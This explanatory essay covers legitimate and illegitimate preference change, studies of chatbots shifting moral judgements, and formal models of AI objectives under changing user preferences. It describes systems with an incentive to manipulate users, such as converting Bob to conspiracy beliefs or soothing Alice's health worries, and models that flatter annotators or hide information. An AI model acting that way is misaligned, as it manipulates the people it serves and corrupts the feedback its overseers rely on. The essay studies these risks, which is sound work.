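People who become disabled often change their goals, learn new skills and stop comparing themselves with the same people as before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), most disabled people say that their lives go well, and they rate their lives far more highly than people without disabilities would guess. Some philosophers dismiss these reports as sour grapes.

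Martha Nussbaum calls a preference adaptive if it is for a worse option than the person could have had. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that we can't assume disability makes a life worse in order to dismiss people who say it doesn't, because that is the question at issue. Elster's account avoids this circularity because it depends only on how the preference formed. But it applies to many ordinary preferences too. Someone who moves abroad or has a child also adjusts to a new set of options, and we don't usually discount their contentment for that reason.

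Disabled people also know things about their lives that others have to imagine, so some of what looks like adaptation comes from their having better information. And they don't adapt to everything. A review by Avram Hiller found that in most studies disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than other people do, which we wouldn't expect if their standards simply fell to match their circumstances.

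The philosopher Begon suggests that a preference can be a reliable guide to someone's interests but not to what society owes them. For example, a wheelchair user might sensibly lose interest in the upper floor of a library that has no lift. An assistant could respect that when suggesting weekend activities, but the library couldn't use it as an excuse for not installing a lift.

### Steering one's own change

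In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence how people's values change. Developers therefore need to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. "Legitimate" describes how a change happens, much as we can call an election legitimate without liking the winner. Ammann judges the process because the person's standards for judging the result change too, as with the convert.

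Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches videos chosen by a recommender system and becomes obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate, and Finley's somewhere in between.

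The difference is how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Influence can weaken this ability even when the person chose freely at the start. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first few meetings, but the cult then wore down her ability to leave. Finley could always have closed the app, but a system that encourages compulsive viewing makes it harder to stop and ask whether to go on.

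To use this as a test of whether a new preference should count, we need an argument like the following:

1. The same new preference can come from a process the person steers or from one that takes control away from them.
2. The person's later approval can't reliably show which it was, because either process can produce approval.
3. A new preference is the person's own only if they could steer the process that produced it.
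4. An observer should give weight only to preferences that are the person's own.
5. The observer should therefore discount any change the person couldn't steer, even if they now approve of it.

Daniel and Elsa show that the first two premises are plausible, but the demand for steering is hard to square with education. A pupil who comes to care about historical accuracy didn't choose to have history lessons and couldn't have stopped them. We could reply that good teaching leaves pupils better able to question what they have learned. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) treats Socratic philosophy as the only general model so far for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. If we accept this reply, it is enough for pupils to be able to steer by the end of the process. A school that taught its pupils never to read outsiders' books would still fail the demand, because it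 would leave them less able to question what they had learned.

Advertising can be a problem because people don't know how it influences them. Colburn discusses an advert that links a brand of cosmetics to an unconscious desire for adventure. Shoppers are free to ignore the advert, but it works only because they don't notice the link, which would seem ridiculous if stated openly. People can't control an influence they don't notice, so the test has to cover knowledge as well as freedom. A poster announcing a lower price would pass the test because shoppers can tell how it influences them.

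Therapy usually changes preferences in an acceptable way, because clients choose it, can stop, and hear how it is supposed to work. Medication may change what someone cares about without giving them any reason to care, but that seems acceptable if they knew what it might do and could stop taking it. Severe depression is a harder case, since it can leave people with little ability to direct their lives, and a treatment they didn't choose might restore that ability.

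Addiction has the opposite effect. A person may take the first dose freely and with full information, but each further dose makes it harder to stop. Frankfurt's willing addict approves of the craving, so their drug-taking passes the endorsement test but fails this one. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion using Colburn's account, which rules out manipulation and induced addiction but allows learning and character planning.

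Falling in love is a counterexample to the argument as stated. People don't decide to fall in love, and many have tried to stop and failed. If a preference were our own only when we could steer how it formed, a man's preference for his wife's company would not be his own, which is absurd. A more plausible premise is that a preference is suspect when something has damaged the person's ability to examine or resist it. People in love can usually still notice faults, listen to their friends and leave. A partner who cuts them off from their friends takes away some of that ability.

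A preference with a bad history should also still get some weight. A defective process is a reason to check the preference again once the influence has gone. Suppose Elsa leaves the cult, learns how it influenced her, and still goes to jazz concerts ten years later. The cult gave her the taste but no longer sustains it, and an assistant that refused to book her tickets would not be helping her.

A standard based on process will also rule out some changes that most people would welcome. Ammann accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. But he thinks abandoning the standard would risk much worse outcomes.

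### When the earlier self could not have judged

Suppose a couple decide to have a child after years of thought and conversations with other parents, with nobody pressuring them. Their way of deciding is about as sound as it could be, but parenthood is one of what L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, so they still can't foresee what they will care about afterwards. Paul's other examples include nearly dying and immersing oneself in an unfamiliar culture.

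The couple can't compare their options in the usual way because they can't score life with a child. They could ask parents how happy they are, but those parents would answer using the values that parenthood gave them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) contrasts such changes with learning. Learning makes someone's preferences better informed, but a genuine change of values doesn't make them more informed or rational in any sense.

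A sound process is therefore good evidence that a change was not a bias, but it can't show that the new preferences are better. If one of the couple loved their research and stops caring about it after the birth, the change may have involved no mistake at any step. Before the birth, an observer who wanted to help them decide would still have to choose between that person's current ranking and the one they would have afterwards.

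Agnes Callard thinks the earlier self is less helpless than this suggests, because people can work rationally towards values they don't yet have. As Ammann explains, Callard holds that they can do this by acting on "proleptic" reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Someone who wants to appreciate fine cooking can't yet taste everything that is good about it, but they can taste enough to keep trying. Similarly, Daniel can't fully judge the jazz lover he will become, but he has a reason to keep listening.

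This answer works well for gradual changes, where the person can check along the way whether their hunch was right. It is less convincing for parenthood, because babysitting a niece gives only a faint idea of it and having a child can't be reversed. It doesn't help with an unplanned pregnancy or a car crash, where the person wasn't working towards anything. Aspiration can also lead people to terrible outcomes. A recruit who half understands the appeal of a cult's devotion and tries hard to feel it fully is an aspirant too, although Daniel still differs from that recruit because he can stop.

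### Whether conversations with AI change what people value

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions on particular issues, which can change because of new beliefs alone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults talked for an average of about nine minutes with a language model that tried to change their minds about a political issue. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. So persuasion can last, but it may not change what people want, since someone who turns against a policy may only have come to think that it costs too much.

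In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for four weeks, then randomly assigned some of them to a version that slipped in arguments against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) for eight weeks. These voters' attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), compared with 0.36 for another group after one openly persuasive conversation.

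The hidden persuasion was weak partly because the subject rarely came up, and 40 per cent of that group never saw it mentioned. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, which makes the gap between the two effects look larger than it would later. But if the open effect faded as much as the effect in the British study did, about 0.14 would remain after a month, still four times the hidden effect. This is reassuring about covert persuasion on one policy, but we can learn little from it about values.

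Two other experiments looked at moral judgements. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts they had rated above 5 and for strictness about those below. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, ratings of the acts it had defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people it had urged to be stricter, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

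The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there by chance, just as Alice's dinners improve after a bad run. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the cause. But the neutral chatbot's cases started near the middle on average, so they are a poor comparison. The study also measured judgements of particular acts, so a rating could change because someone thought of an innocent explanation for, say, a manager promoting a relative.

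Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closer to measuring values. They used 20 dilemmas to estimate separately how far each of 124 people leaned towards following moral rules and towards producing the best consequences. A week later, participants discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot that argued from one of these principles. Afterwards, the group that heard arguments for rules leaned 0.90 standard deviations more towards rules than the other group, which leaned 0.98 standard deviations more towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These are large effects, but participants faced the same dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

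The most direct evidence on values comes from Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They gave 200 Americans three dilemmas in which someone's personal interests conflicted with their obligations to others. After advising the person in each dilemma, participants completed a standard questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, three quarters of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed text written by AI. The models had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values.

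Even so, people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from values such as achievement and power. The shift had disappeared by the next dilemma, so it looks more like a taste shock than a genuine change. The conversations took a few minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time to think may have caused some of the shift.

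Rahman and colleagues asked about a new dilemma each time and found no lasting effect, while Lyu and colleagues repeated their dilemmas and found one. But Lyu and colleagues' chatbots also argued for a principle, unlike Rahman and colleagues', so we can't tell which difference mattered. Together, the studies give good evidence that AI systems that argue for a position can shift people's moral judgements for weeks, but none shows a lasting change in people's general priorities.

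AI systems can also change what people want from AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI reported a 5.8-percentage-point stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Some may have acquired a new desire, while others may just have discovered that they enjoyed such conversations.

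*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude in December 2025. Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. The researchers looked for users who handed their moral judgement to the AI, for example by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

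Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a user's value judgements had visibly become distorted. They did find users who regretted sending messages Claude had written for them, some of whom said things like "it wasn't me". They warn that distorted values could easily go undetected, because a transcript rarely shows what someone valued beforehand, and people who come to regret advice may never return to say so. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got more approval than average, which is another reason not to rely on approval alone.

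### Whether behaviour shows the process

Daniel, Elsa and Finley might all buy tickets to the same concert, and the purchases wouldn't show how each of them came to want one. Their behaviour while their preferences were changing is more informative. If Elsa had tried to leave and other members had brought her back, that would be good evidence that she wasn't in control, though effective influence may never provoke resistance.

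An observer could also test a preference by changing the person's options. If someone lowers the vine and the fox eats the grapes, his contempt for them probably depended on their being out of reach. But a Stoic who had learned to want only what was available might eat them too. The test shows that the preference depends on the options, but it doesn't show whether the person understood why.

Randomised experiments can show that an influence changed people by comparing them with similar people who weren't exposed to it. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting an AI system's influence using a similar comparison, between how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed under a baseline. Where the preferences are hidden, they would compare the person's likely actions instead. This measures how much and how fast someone changes, but it may not distinguish an excellent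 teacher from a cult, since both might change a person a great deal in a year. The comparison is also difficult to make for one individual, because nobody can observe how the same person would have developed without the system.

An observer therefore needs a record of how the change happened, except where a struggle is visible. The record would have to cover what the person wanted beforehand, what they saw and who chose it, what they knew about its purpose, and whether they could have stopped. The Claude transcripts usually didn't show what the person wanted beforehand.

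Alice's assistant may already have much of this record in its logs. Suppose she stops worrying about her diet over six months. The logs might show that she described her test results and asked difficult questions about them, or that the assistant changed the subject whenever she mentioned her health. She could order the same dinners in either case. The observer would still need a normative assumption to call the assistant's evasions a defect, but that assumption would probably be less controversial than one about what Alice ought to eat.

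## What an AI system should do when the question is unsettled

Alice's assistant has to place her order or refuse it tonight, well before anyone could tell from its logs whether her priorities have changed. Either choice favours one version of Alice over another. Carroll and colleagues built their formal model of changing rewards to make such choices explicit, and used it to compare eight rules for making them.

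### A model in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has a whole family of reward functions instead:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

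- S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the AI system can take.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state is the θ of the six-step argument, the person's whole condition at one moment.
- T gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
- R_θ gives the scores of a person in cognitive state θ.

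Because T covers θ as well as the world, the system's actions can change the person who scores them.

When a person's reward function can change, a policy can be best by one reward function and terrible by another. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Preferences can change without causing this ambiguity. For example, if a mild liking for tea grows into a strong one, bringing tea is best by both reward functions.

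The case of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, is ambiguous. If the system goes by his original scores (10 for being left alone, −100 for exposure), it should never expose him to conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer. If it goes by the scores he would have as a believer (−100 for being left alone, 100 for exposure), it should always expose him, even if he later stopped believing. More data about Bob would not remove the ambiguity, because in the model the system already knows both sets of scores and exactly how its actions would change him.

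### When influence pays

Over three steps, a system that scores each step by the view Bob holds at the time converts him. The result depends on how far ahead the system plans:

| Steps the system plans for | Total if it leaves Bob alone | Total if it exposes him every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over H steps, exposing him yields a total reward of 100(H − 2) and leaving him alone yields 10H, so influence yields more reward whenever the system plans for three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change, a system that adds up felt rewards will cause the change if its horizon is long enough. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal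 policy under it makes the person's reward function develop differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing.

According to Carroll and colleagues, no reward-learning method can guarantee that the two Bobs' scores are on a common scale. A defender of this objective would need a common scale to argue from the scores that Bob really is better off as a believer. Bob also couldn't protect himself by giving exposure a much lower score, because the believer could respond by raising his own score.

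Another of their examples is harder to defend. A person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence would put them in a frame of mind where they score being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. They prefer being left alone in both frames of mind. But over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximizes the total would influence them, though they never want it, because both scores are higher in the second frame of mind.

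Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets attention immediately and loses users' trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but if each choice maximises the predicted viewing time for the whole session, and developers keep retraining it on the results, it can end up with the same policy as a long-range planner.

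### Holding people to their first preferences

Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he wasn't already a conspiracy theorist when developers learned those preferences. In that case, the system leaves him alone however far ahead it plans. If he already was one, it keeps exposing him to conspiracy theories, and it would convert him again if he lost his beliefs. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Learning his preferences again every few months might not free him, since he would ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

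Alice's assistant would permanently refuse fast food if the developers learned her preferences in the week she made her rule, and permanently encourage it if they learned them during a month when she was eating burgers.

A system that always follows people's initial preferences can still change those people. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then lose the ambition and hate the life. By his initial preferences, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep urging him to write, even though each step would lose him 10 points by the preferences he has by then.

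### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues work out what a system would do in these examples under each of eight objectives. In the table, Bob starts out unconverted, and the system plans far enough ahead to benefit from influence.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Rewards a system for making people easier to satisfy |
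| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Urges him to write until the last step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Urges him to write | Locks in the starting preferences and can make the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Urges him to write | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still influence them |
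| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence too, and often all action |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Urges him to write | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state, chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from that state |
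| ParetoUD | Those of every cognitive state the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Diana, the tired woman with the AI personal trainer, has the same scores as Bob, so the table applies to her too. The five objectives that leave Bob alone also leave Diana alone, and the two that convert Bob nudge her to exercise. Only privileged reward can treat the two cases differently, because somebody chooses the correct state by hand for each.

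The examples are tiny and their numbers are invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. Some of the failures resemble known problems. Annotators who train language models judge an answer after reading it, which makes the training similar to final reward. Because only their opinion at the end counts, a model can gain by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

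### Calling a change a bias is choosing an objective

An observer who treats a change as a bias has chosen a privileged reward function, one set of scores that counts as correct throughout. If Alice's taste for fast food is an error, the correct scores are the ones she had when she made the rule, and the assistant uses them for every dinner, including the dinners she asks for now. The correct scores are tonight's if her earlier strictness was the error. Carroll and colleagues place in this group both methods that correct for cognitive biases, such as Evans and colleagues' model of the diner and the donut shop, and proposals to serve what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly.

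An observer who accepts every change in Alice's preferences as genuine has chosen either real-time reward or final reward. Real-time reward scores each dinner by what Alice wants that evening, while final reward scores every dinner by what she wants at the end. Under either one, a system that can change her preferences has an incentive to do so.

Suppose, as before, that a healthy dinner is worth 12 to Alice, and that fast food is worth 6 while she puts her health first and 14 once she cares more about enjoying her meals. Her assistant can bring about this change in one evening by ordering fast food and soothing her worries. Over H evenings, the total real-time reward is 6 + 14(H − 1) if the assistant changes her preferences and 12H if it doesn't, so changing them earns more when H is at least 5. Under final reward, changing them earns more even when H is 1, because the changed Alice values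 that first fast-food dinner at 14.

One compromise is to take a weighted average of the scores. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people facing such changes weigh the preferences of their past, present and future selves. If w is the weight on the Alice who enjoys her food, fast food is worth 6(1 − w) + 14w, which is more than 12 when w is above 0.75. But her scores don't determine what w should be. Carroll and colleagues consider the proposal a significant step forward, though they point out that even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans if someone chooses new ones at each decision.

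### Improvement by every reward function

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that needs no weights. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the scores of cognitive state θ. Every version of the person must find the policy at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one version without making it worse for another. This is the objective they call ParetoUD. It extends a test that Pettigrew suggested for nudges, which is that the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

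The rule does allow some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor agrees that remaining undecided is worst. A system could therefore encourage either career.

With Bob, the rule permits only inaction. These are the totals over three steps:

| Policy | By Bob's original scores | By the believer's scores |
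|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 30 | −300 |
| Expose him once | −80 | −100 |
| Expose him every time | −300 | 300 |

Any exposure takes the original Bob below 30. Conflicts like this will be common, because under this rule every version of the person that the system could produce has a veto, including versions that would otherwise never exist. For example, the system could not show Bob a video debunking a conspiracy theory if he might become a believer who would hate the video.

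Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the test, so a system that followed this rule would probably do very little. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, but suggest that if none of a system's possible actions is good by every reward function, developers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all. That seems right for a system meant to change people, but less convincing for an assistant that orders dinner.

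For Alice, the result depends on what happens if the assistant does nothing. If a healthy dinner would arrive by standing order, fast food fails the test, because it is worth only 6 to the Alice who made the rule. A home-made burger that both Alices score at 13 would pass. If she would otherwise ring the burger bar herself, placing the same order also passes, because it leaves both Alices no worse off. An assistant could use the test to look for suggestions like the home-made burger, but it would need another way to decide when there are none.

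### Keeping several explanations open

The assistant could instead assign a probability to each explanation of Alice's request and ask her about it. Suppose the right response is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, the annoyance of being asked subtracts 1, and her answer leads to the right response nine times out of ten. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average, so the assistant should ask unless it is more than 80 per cent sure which response is right.

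An assistant that starts with two equally likely explanations would get 5 on average by guessing, but only 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 by asking a question whose answer reveals nothing. "Are you sure?" is probably such a question, since Alice would say yes both during a craving and after a genuine change. Asking whether she has heard from her doctor, or what she wants next Thursday, would reveal more. If the assistant is still unsure, it could order once and leave the rule in place. That limits the harm to one dinner if she was having a lapse, or some irritation tomorrow if she wasn't.

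One objection is that asking also influences people. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read about its survival rate than when they read about its death rate, though the odds were the same. An assistant that asked "Do you want to give up on your health goals?" would get different answers from one that asked "Do you still want me to refuse fast food?" This is a reason to ask neutrally and more than once, but a weak reason not to ask, since refusing without asking influences Alice too.

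A more serious problem is that probabilities are useful only while there is a fact to discover. Alice's answers could make it nearly certain that she used to put health first and now puts pleasure first. The assistant would still need a rule for whether to serve her old preferences or her new ones.

### Doing what people want now

Rohin Shah's rule is that an AI system should do what people want now and change as they change. Shah told the Future of Life Institute that inverse reinforcement learning is useful for getting good short-term behaviour, such as not breaking vases, but not for setting a long-term goal. Under this rule, the assistant would order Alice's fast food tonight without concluding anything about what she should eat in ten years.

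The main objection is that the system may have caused what people want now. If Alice's assistant has spent six months soothing her worries, following her present wishes completes a change the assistant started. Looking only at the present doesn't prevent this, as the clickbait example shows.

Shah would probably reply with Paul Christiano's idea of a corrigible system, one that is trying to help. Shah expects the system to keep the person in effective control and to ask whether their values have changed. Such an assistant would have no reason to soothe Alice's worries to get a higher satisfaction score. This reply is reasonable, but it describes how a good system would behave rather than how to train one, and Shah acknowledged not having the correct method yet.

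Shah's rule is also less clear about tonight than it seems, because what Alice means may differ from what she says. She might want the burger and still want an assistant that holds her to her own rule. Shah suggests that systems could learn how people want an algorithm to infer their preferences. They could also learn the norms people live by, such as not smashing glasses in restaurants. One norm that many people follow applies to Alice. If a friend has asked you to stop them from doing something, you don't give in the first time they ask to do it.

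### Acting as a good assistant would

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll co-wrote, argues that an AI system should follow the norms of its role instead of maximising anyone's preferences. Developers already do something like this when they ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than what the annotators would like for themselves.

A good general-purpose assistant would not claim to be certain about what someone wants, or carry preferences from one setting to another without good reason. If a choice is hard, it would help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It would recognise that the person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and let those values grow without manipulating them. It would also respect other people's interests.

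Such an assistant might remind Alice of the rule, tell her anything relevant about her health, and then let her decide. A considerate friend would probably do the same. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

The ideal can support either refusing Alice's request or placing the order. Her concern for her health could take priority over her request, but respecting her autonomy is a reason to order. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives no definitive criteria and leaves them for society to settle.

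A role can still have useful rules even if nobody has settled which self is the real one. For example, a published standard could require assistants to keep enforcing a user's "refuse me" instruction for 24 hours after the user withdraws it, and to explain this delay when the user gives the instruction. Alice would then know what she was agreeing to. A craving would usually pass within a day, and if she had genuinely changed her mind, she would only have to wait an evening. The standard would still favour her earlier self for that day, but she could have chosen a different delay, or none.

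### Limiting how far a system changes people

Kanwal and Tran think AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so developers should control how they do it. In their "Constructive Alignment", a system maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints. They treat preferences as layered, from immediate wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. The last column shows how their constraints apply to the assistant that soothes away Alice's worries about her health.

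| Constraint | What it requires | The soothing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between the person's layers of preference | Could pass, because her wants and values agree once she stops caring about her health |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret, judged by the preferences the person has at the end | Passes, because she approves |
| Bounded influence | A limited gap between the person's preferences and those they would have had under a baseline | Fails if the limit is strict enough |
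| Epistemic integrity | No growth in the factual errors that shape the person's preferences | Fails if her worries were justified |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want | Probably fails, because she stops considering other ways to eat |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward because it relies on the person's view at the end. Inner coherence has a similar weakness. Kanwal and Tran want systems to bring people's practical goals into line with their deeper commitments, but they measure only how much these layers disagree, so a system could reduce the disagreement by weakening the commitments. Preventing manipulation therefore depends mostly on the other three constraints.

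Bounded influence limits the sum of the monthly gaps between the person's preferences and the baseline. Suppose Alice gives health a weight of 0.8, which would stay the same under the baseline, and the assistant lowers it by 0.1 a month. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. If the limit is 1, their sum reaches it in the fourth month and exceeds it in the fifth.

A lasting change keeps adding to the sum. If a cookery course permanently raised the weight by 0.1, that change would break the same limit in the eleventh month, while a one-month swing of 0.5 would not. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit meant to control the speed of change. As written, though, it caps the size of the gap at each moment, so it would also forbid a large change that took ten years.

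Much also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for educational software, and acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when the person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. An assistant that strengthened Alice's resolve to eat well would be using up its allowance if compared with no help at all, but might not be if compared with a good dietitian. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the limits and the measures open, and argue that stating these choices lets people examine them. This is an advantage over a recommender whose developers make the same choices without realizing it.

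An assistant under these constraints could probably still place tonight's order, because one burger would hardly change what Alice cares about. Whether it should do so depends on its estimate of her well-being, which requires deciding how much her craving counts.
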